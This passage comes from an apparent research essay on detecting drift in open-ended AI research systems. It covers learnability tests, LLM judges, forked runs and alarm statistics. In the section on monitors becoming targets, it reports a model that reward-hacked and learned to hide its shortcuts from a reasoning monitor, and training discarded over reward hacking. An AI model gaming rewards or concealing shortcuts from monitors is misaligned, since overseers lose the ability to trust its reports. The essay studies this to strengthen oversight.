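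Researchers could test whether all these aids help people judge importance using a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts make judgements with a model's help and researchers compare them with experts' judgements. For example, physicists might use debates and critiques to rank 100 results in algebra by importance, and algebraists could rank the same results independently. If the aids didn't bring the physicists' ranking closer to the algebraists', there would be little reason to rely on the aids once no experts were available to check.

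### Testing whether people can still learn from the work

If people can still follow a system, its work should meet the learnability condition that Hughes and colleagues set, so studying more of it should help people predict what comes later. Researchers could test this as follows:

1. Hold back a set of recent artifacts.
2. Divide people with similar training into two groups at random. One group studies the first half of the earlier work, and the other studies all of it.
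3. Ask both groups to predict or use the held-back artifacts. They might pick the real result from several plausible ones, fill in a missing step of a proof, or apply a new method to a fresh problem.
4. Subtract the score of the group with the shorter history from the score of the group with the longer one. The difference is the gain from studying more of the work.
5. Repeat the test every six months with new people and new artifacts.

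| Held-back artifacts from (invented data) | Score after half the history | Score after all of it | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50% | 64% | 14 |
| December | 46% | 55% | 9 |
| The following June | 41% | 42% | 1 |
| The following December | 40% | 40% | 0 |

One low gain could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, researchers would need about 390 answers from each group, or more if each person gives several. But if the gain stayed near zero for a year after being clearly positive, these readers could probably no longer follow the work.

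Study time complicates the comparison because the second group has twice as much to read. If both groups get ten hours, the second spends half as long on each artifact. If the second group gets 20, the extra time could explain its gain. Researchers therefore need to test several study times. If the gain disappears with ten hours of study but returns with 40, people can still learn the work, but it now takes them longer.

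Evaluators are also limited by memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine somebody reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article about the chain rule becomes harder to follow, so a longer history of articles stops helping even though each one is clear. Letting some participants keep notes and search the archive would show whether forgetting was the problem.

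The result also depends on who takes part. Graph theorists might learn nothing from work that chemists could follow easily, and a team might understand work that none of its members could follow alone. Researchers should include specialists in the fields the system has moved into as well as the ones it started in.

A low gain can also mean that there was nothing to learn. To check this, researchers can give the same material to an AI learner that hasn't seen it before. If the AI improves and people don't, the work probably contains a pattern that people are missing. If neither improves, the artifacts may have little in common.

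### What people have learned from superhuman systems

Go provides the largest real example of people learning from a system that surpasses them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose markedly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

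Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain this, because quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the AI's preferred move, and in replies to opponents who had just played something the AI would not have chosen. Players had apparently learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions, which is what a learnability test is meant to detect.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with a strong program's choices. Seeing AlphaGo's games from March 2016 onward seems to have improved their play little. They improved after October 2017, when open-source programs let them see how an AI evaluated each position and how it would answer other moves. These explanations may have caused this improvement, but the timing doesn't prove it, because players had also had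 more time by then and could practise with the new programs. Still, if a learnability test shows no gain, the work might be badly explained rather than beyond human reach.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people specific chess ideas from AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns absent from human games and kept those they could teach to another AI. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and attempted new ones.

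| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | New puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the study was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain amounts to a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so the players may have improved only because the new puzzles were easier. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. The players were also among the best in the world, so their improvement doesn't show that club players could learn the same ideas.

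Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether such knowledge lasts after the machine is gone. Their 1,155 participants earned points by choosing routes through a network in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. Each group had five successive generations of eight players, and each new player could learn from someone in the previous generation. In 15 groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had found the best strategy. In nine of these groups, human players continued to use that strategy in every later generation. In the 15 groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered it.

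Only about 30–50% of players in the groups that started with machines could describe the strategy in words. The groups could still preserve it because new players saw the scores of five possible teachers and could copy a good one. Testing people individually might therefore underestimate what a research community can learn from a system.

In all these studies, people knew what counted as success because the aim was to win a game or earn points. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery spreads when it is hard for people to find, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. Research seldom offers such a clear sign of which results are better. A positive gain on a learnability test would show that people can follow a system's work, but an endless family of similar theorems would also pass easily. A gain of zero wouldn't make the work worthless, as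 AlphaFold shows, but it would be a warning that those people's ratings no longer rest on understanding.

### Requiring a person to explain the result

STOC has adopted a practical version of this idea for its 2027 meeting. Authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper, and the conference treats a paper without one as withdrawn. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover why the problem is relevant to the field, why the results are interesting, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but one of them must present it on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

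The organisers also limited authors to five submissions each and made the papers public under their authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. The organisers describe the rules as experiments. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC lists 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members.

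A good talk is evidence that at least one person can give a coherent account of the result. It is weaker evidence that the speaker understands it, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. The speaker also has to explain why the result is important, but wants the paper accepted and so has an incentive to make it sound important.

The owner of an open-ended system could apply the same rule to a random sample of artifacts. Someone with suitable training would get a week to study each one, then explain it to other experts and answer their questions. If people managed this for 80% of the sample one year and 30% the next, human understanding would be falling behind. The sample has to include artifacts that nobody volunteers to explain. Otherwise it would be like a conference where authors withdraw the papers they can't present, so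 the published programme looks well understood no matter how many were withdrawn.

### Language models as judges of research

When people can't keep up with the research, another AI is the obvious substitute. Language models may know the literature better than any single reviewer, and they can read an entire archive. Human reviewers also set a modest standard, since *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a correlation of only about 0.41 between the scores that different people give the same paper.

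Agreement with reviewers is a poor test of whether a model can recognise valuable work, so some researchers compare a model's judgement with later events. *ForeSci* does this with 500 tasks about AI research. In each task, a model sees only papers published before a certain date and decides, for example, which direction will gain momentum or which obstacle matters most. *ForeSci* compares these decisions with later papers, and separately estimates how persuasive a human reviewer would find each answer.

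Turning a model into a research agent improved its persuasiveness more than its agreement with later developments. With one type of agent, GPT-5.2's persuasiveness score rose from 0.688 to 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its agreement rose only from 0.619 to 0.640. Agents often cited relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by mistaking a symptom for a cause. Adding a check for such errors before the final answer raised agreement by 0.028 on average. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

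*HindSight* (2026) found that research ideas that language models rated as more novel tended to match later influential work less well. The models favoured ambitious, broadly stated ideas over more specific ones that were closer to what researchers later published. Judging ideas by how well they match later work also rewards conformity, because an idea that opened an entirely new direction might match nothing published in the 30 months the study covered. *ForeSci* has a similar limitation, since it rewards predicting where a field will go, even if the field is wrong to go there.

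Reading a model's reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' explanations closely resembled the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better.

It is easier to get a model to judge the evidence for a finding. In *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), agents explore data from 40 published studies without being told what to find, and a fixed language model scores their claims out of 100. Ninety points depend on criteria such as whether others can check the evidence, whether the agent ran controls and whether the finding holds in other data. The other ten are for novelty and none are for importance, so a well-supported finding that nobody cares about could score close to 100.

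### When the judge shares the system's taste

A language model is a particularly risky judge of a system built on the same model or trained on similar data. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found language-model judges tend to favour their own output. The judge and the system may also rate the same subjects as interesting, even if the writing style doesn't reveal which model produced the work.

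Suppose a system chooses tasks by estimating how much people will value them. It will tend to choose tasks that it has overrated, simply because those look best. A judge can correct this only if it makes different mistakes. If the two models' errors vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r, then on average

judge's overestimate = r × system's overestimate.

If the chosen tasks are two points worse than the system estimates and r is 0.8, the judge will overrate them by 1.6 points, correcting only 0.4 points of the error. If r is zero, the judge's ratings will be right on average. Adding more judges with the same taste wouldn't help, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. The system's work could still be rated highly as it moved further towards subjects that only the models rate as interesting.

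A judge from another developer should reduce the overlap. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of similar size from a different family could detect errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker did better. These are again tests of correctness, and models from different families may make different factual mistakes but still have similar tastes, because their developers train them on much of the same public text.

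Researchers can estimate r by having people rate a sample of tasks and comparing those ratings with both models'. Researchers can then choose the judge whose errors overlap least with the system's. But this works only for tasks people can still assess, and the overlap could be larger where the models have fewer human opinions to learn from. They could get some warning by sorting the sample by difficulty. If r rises from 0.3 on the easiest tasks to 0.7 on the hardest that people can judge, researchers shouldn't trust the AI judge on anything harder.

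## How can the signals be combined to detect drift?

Any one signal can change without drift or stay the same despite it. For example, semantic distance grows when a system finds a better subject, and ratings may hold steady during drift only because the writing has improved. Watching several signals together can rule out some of these explanations, but researchers have to plan the comparisons before the run begins.

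### Before the run

Researchers first need baseline ratings, test scores and semantic distances for an initial batch of work, along with the same figures for comparable human work. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a human baseline to study conversations between language models. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. On average, the second half of a conversation was 0.19 from its opening, measured as one minus cosine similarity. That distance is hard to interpret without the human baseline. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further from their openings, so the models' conversations moved unusually little.

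The next step is to fix the measures before the system runs. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, did this when they tested Station, a system in which six AI agents choose their own research directions and read one another's results. Before any run, they divided the findings of three recent papers into lists of 10 to 12 items, so that nobody could adjust the lists to suit the results. They gave the agents each paper's question but withheld its findings, then counted how many items the agents rediscovered. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of the items on average, compared with no more than 20.6% for the other systems they tried.

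A plan for detecting drift should also state whose interests count, how to draw the samples and how large a change will raise an alarm. Otherwise, researchers can nearly always find something that looks like drift. If they track five signals in each of 20 niches, they make 100 comparisons a month. With a 5% chance of a false positive in each, about five will look significant in a month when nothing has changed. Researchers can still investigate patterns they didn't plan for, but they should confirm them on work from the next period.

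### During the run

Kong and colleagues divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds. For a research system, sampling after equal amounts of computing may be better than sampling after equal amounts of time, because a system that speeds up does more work each month.

Some signals also take longer to collect than others. Researchers might measure distance weekly, collect ratings monthly, run held-out tests quarterly and look for outside use once a year. They should combine the results by the date the system produced the work. For example, outside use found in December may involve work from June, so it belongs with the ratings of that work.

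Each round of ratings also needs planted items of known value, such as anchors and worthless restatements, which can show whether the round should count. Arjmandi applied a similar rule to game-playing agents, inserting artificial entries throughout each agent's working material and excluding any run in which too few of them were recovered. Together with limits on errors and on the amount of text, this rule excluded four of the first eight runs, and each exclusion exposed a real fault. A drift study could discard any round in which raters score the worthless items above the anchors.

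Planted questions can test what the system chooses to work on. A team could offer it ten questions that experts consider important and see how many it takes up. If it pursues eight in January and two in July, its preferences have probably changed, though it may have found better questions to work on. The team should run this test on a copy of the system, because the questions could influence its later work.

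### Forking a run

A single run can lose relevance through bad luck, such as an early discovery that leads into a dull field. To measure how much an open-ended search depends on its history, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a search for a fixed interval and then forking it into independent copies with different random seeds. The same experiment can help distinguish bad luck from systematic drift.

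Suppose researchers fork a system into eight copies and let each run for three months. The table shows two possible outcomes, measured as the change in average rating after correction with anchors.

| Invented data | Fork 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic trend | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| Chance divergence | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.01 |

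The forks in the first row all declined by similar amounts. Their standard deviation is 0.16, so the standard error of their average is 0.16/√8, or about 0.06, and chance is very unlikely to explain an average fall of 0.55. In the second row, the average is close to zero and the standard error is 0.22, although someone who saw only Fork 1 would worry more about that system.

Fork 1 in the second row may still have drifted. If so, restarting it from the saved copy would probably help. A systematic trend would probably recur after a restart, so the developers would have to find its cause.

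The cause could be the system's rules or the archive that all eight forks inherited. Starting a few new runs from the seed goals would help tell which. If the new runs also decline, the rules are the more likely cause.

A test with too few forks can be inconclusive. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) tested whether history affects the course of two simulated worlds. The results went in the expected direction in eight of ten runs in one world and six of seven in the other. If each run were equally likely to go either way, results at least this one-sided would occur 5.5% and 6.3% of the time, so the paper treats the evidence as only suggestive. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) used 30 independent runs for each of four prompts, and in each run a language model repeatedly altered a computer program. This many runs were practical because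 each had only 300 steps. Eight forks of a system that runs for months would need eight times as much compute as one, and shorter forks could miss a slow decline.

Researchers also need to save the system's state regularly. *AgentGA* (2026) describes a program-writing system whose language-model calls have no fixed random seed, so nobody can replay a run exactly. Researchers can fork such a run from a point before an alarm only if they saved a copy at that point.

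### Reading the signals together

Most combinations of signals have more than one plausible explanation. In the table, "tests" means scores on held-out human-designed tasks, and "comprehension" means how much people learn from studying more of the work.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Competing explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance grows, ratings and tests hold steady | Useful exploration | Better writing supports the ratings, and earlier practice supports the tests | Rate the work in one plain style, and train a copy without the latest tasks |
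| Ratings hold steady, comprehension falls, nobody outside uses the work | Hidden drift | The work is valuable but badly explained or too new to have users | Give readers better explanations and more time, and compare use at the same age |
| Distance holds steady, ratings fall | Trivial variations on the seed goals | People have lost interest in the seed goals | Ask the same people to rate the early work again |
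| Ratings fall, tests improve | Dull tasks that still provide useful practice | The gains come from older tasks | Train a copy without the latest tasks |
| Ratings hold steady, tests stop improving | The learner or the test has reached its limit | The new tasks teach nothing that people want | Train a copy on new tasks written by people, and try a harder test |
| Ratings, comprehension and use all fall | Drift | The system has moved into a field that these people don't know | Recruit specialists in the new field |
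| Nothing changes | No drift | The system has learned to satisfy the measures | Use a measure that has never influenced the system |

Du and Chung's experiment shows how much two signals can differ. In one task, the agents investigated whether a program trained to play a box-pushing puzzle makes plans, and they rediscovered 75.8% of the original paper's findings. But one of that paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals on other matters and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. A team that looked only at rediscovery would have thought the agents' judgement was much better than this expert did. The ratings are one person's opinion, though, and someone who has written about a question may prefer their own approach to it.

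No published study appears to have tracked human ratings, semantic distance, held-out tests and outside use together over one long run. Pal and Mueller come closest with their analysis of the first 103 papers from FARS. They mapped the papers' subjects and tracked an AI reviewer's scores and criticisms. Later papers generally scored higher. Complaints about weak comparisons and missing detail became less common, while complaints that papers had tested their methods too narrowly became more common.

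Without human ratings, held-out tests or records of use, these trends can't settle whether the system was drifting. Pal and Mueller also warn that AI wrote both the papers and the reviews, so errors from the two stages may compound.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 10% of systems like the one under observation are drifting, and that an alarm goes off for 80% of the drifting systems and 20% of the rest. The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems.

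| Systems in which | Drifting | Not drifting | Chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One alarm goes off | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| A second, independent alarm also goes off | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| A second alarm goes off, but half the time it only copies the first | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| A second alarm always copies the first | 80 | 180 | 31% |

One alarm triples the chance of drift from 10% to 30%, so the system is still probably fine. A second alarm that always copies the first doesn't change this, but an independent one raises the chance above 50%. If one of two independent alarms goes off and the other stays silent, the chance returns to 10%.

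More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 20% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, a system that never drifts has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Acting only after alarms in two successive months cuts the yearly chance of acting on false alarms to 32%, but delays the response to real drift by at least a month.

All these rates are assumptions, and researchers would have to estimate the real ones. They could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on human research that experts agree stayed valuable. To estimate the detection rate, they could copy the archive and replace a growing share of the later work with trivial theorems or pointless programs. This would show how much of the work has to be trivial or pointless before the alarm goes off, but real drift may be harder to detect than these artificial examples.

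### Why the signals share errors

Different signals can rely on the same evidence and so miss the same problem. Suppose a paper's abstract says its results will help fight malaria, but nothing in the experiments supports this. Raters who read only the abstract may score the paper highly. The abstract's embedding will lie close to a seed goal about malaria, and a language model may label the paper's cluster "malaria research". All three signals would miss the problem because they rely on the abstract.

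Several signals may also depend on the same people or models. If the experts who rate the work also write the held-out tests, gaps in their interests affect both. If language models propose the tasks, label the clusters and predict human interest, any biases they share can affect all three. Publicity can raise both ratings and citations.

Planted items can reveal some of this overlap. If two signals each miss 20% of worthless items independently, about 4% of the items, or two out of 50, should be missed by both. If both signals miss the same eight out of 50, they are probably making many of the same mistakes. Researchers should then look for a signal that relies on different evidence, such as running the code or asking an outside user what they did with the result.

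### When a monitor becomes a target

A signal can also stop working because developers train the system to satisfy it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) about reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a good score without doing the task properly. One training run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

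Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded an improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused those mentions to fall in the first run. The first run was small and was not part of any production model.

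The Google case concerns shortcuts, so it is only an analogy for relevance. The equivalent would be to penalise an open-ended system whenever it reported that a project had little connection to the seed goals. The system might choose more relevant projects, or it might keep the same projects and stop reporting the weak connection.

In a closer example, Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the models' conversations more varied. Only one, which trained a model to produce diverse output, significantly increased the distance between separate runs. But each run had degenerated into its own repetitive and often meaningless text, and the distance measure counted the differences between these texts as diversity.

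According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use their warnings to find and fix flaws in its training tasks. Developers of an open-ended system could similarly use an alarm to look for a faulty rule without training the system to avoid triggering it.

Deleting forks that raise an alarm can still indirectly favor drift that the alarm misses. Suppose 10 of 20 forks are drifting, and developers delete every fork that raises an alarm. At the rates used above, two drifting forks and eight sound ones would remain on average. The drifting share falls from 50% to 20%, but the alarm missed both remaining drifting forks, and systems built from them may drift in ways it also misses. Developers therefore need at least one measure that never influences which systems they keep.

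### Responding to an alarm

How to respond to an alarm depends on the cost of the response and the cost of doing nothing. Suppose undetected drift would waste $50,000 of computing before the next check. A review that costs $5,000 and reliably finds drift is worthwhile if the chance of drift is above 10%. A pause that costs $40,000 in lost work is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. After one alarm, with a 31% chance of drift, the developers should order a review and let the system continue. Even two independent alarms would not justify the pause.

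A more sensitive alarm saves money only if missed cases cost enough to justify the extra reviews. For the 1,000 systems in the earlier table, reviewing all 260 alarms would cost $1.3 million, and the 20 missed cases would waste another $1 million. An alarm that caught 95% of cases but also flagged half of the systems that hadn't drifted would raise the total from $2.3 million to about $3 million. If each missed case cost $200,000 instead of $50,000, the more sensitive alarm would be cheaper, at $3.7 million against $5.3 million.

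Reviewers should first find out which part of the archive set off the alarm, because a problem confined to one niche may not require changes to the rest of the system. When Sahoo and colleagues counted how often revised answers lost earlier improvements, one of their 189 tasks accounted for 117 of the 170 cases. The reviewers then have to judge the work against its purpose. *Atlas* (2026), which concerns tools for reviewing long agent runs, points out that researchers need to know whether the work stayed relevant to their goal as well as whether it followed the original plan. It proposes keeping the goal in view throughout the review and linking it to each decision and result.

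Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether strange work is worthless or will lead to something useful. To limit the waste, developers can reserve a fixed share of computing for such work, perhaps 10%, and give each project a time limit. If they choose the projects by lottery, they can also estimate how often unexplained work later proves useful. If they chose only the projects that sounded most promising, they would learn little about the rest.

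Redirecting research is less disruptive than pausing it. In Station, agents stop every 50 rounds to assess their work as a human researcher might. One agent had been studying how the puzzle program kept track of fixed walls, which had little to do with planning. After one of these assessments, it turned to the movable boxes, which were central to the question. Station also has a supervising agent that makes the others keep to their proposed projects for a set time.

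When Du and Chung removed both features, the share of findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They made only three runs of each version and didn't test the features separately. A language model writes the assessments, so it may miss the same problems that the agents miss. A rule against changing projects could also keep a drifting project going. Developers can test a redirection by applying it to half of the forks and comparing them with the rest.

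Sahoo and colleagues stop a run automatically when their drift index passes its threshold. An open-ended system could pass such a threshold by making a valuable change of subject, so people should review the work before pausing a run for long.

Anthropic's response to reward hacking gives some idea of how much time stopping can take. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and reviewed every task. More than 10% were broken, set up incorrectly or had other problems such as reward hacking. These problems concerned how models earned their scores, not whether people valued the work, but reviewing an open-ended system's rules could take just as long.
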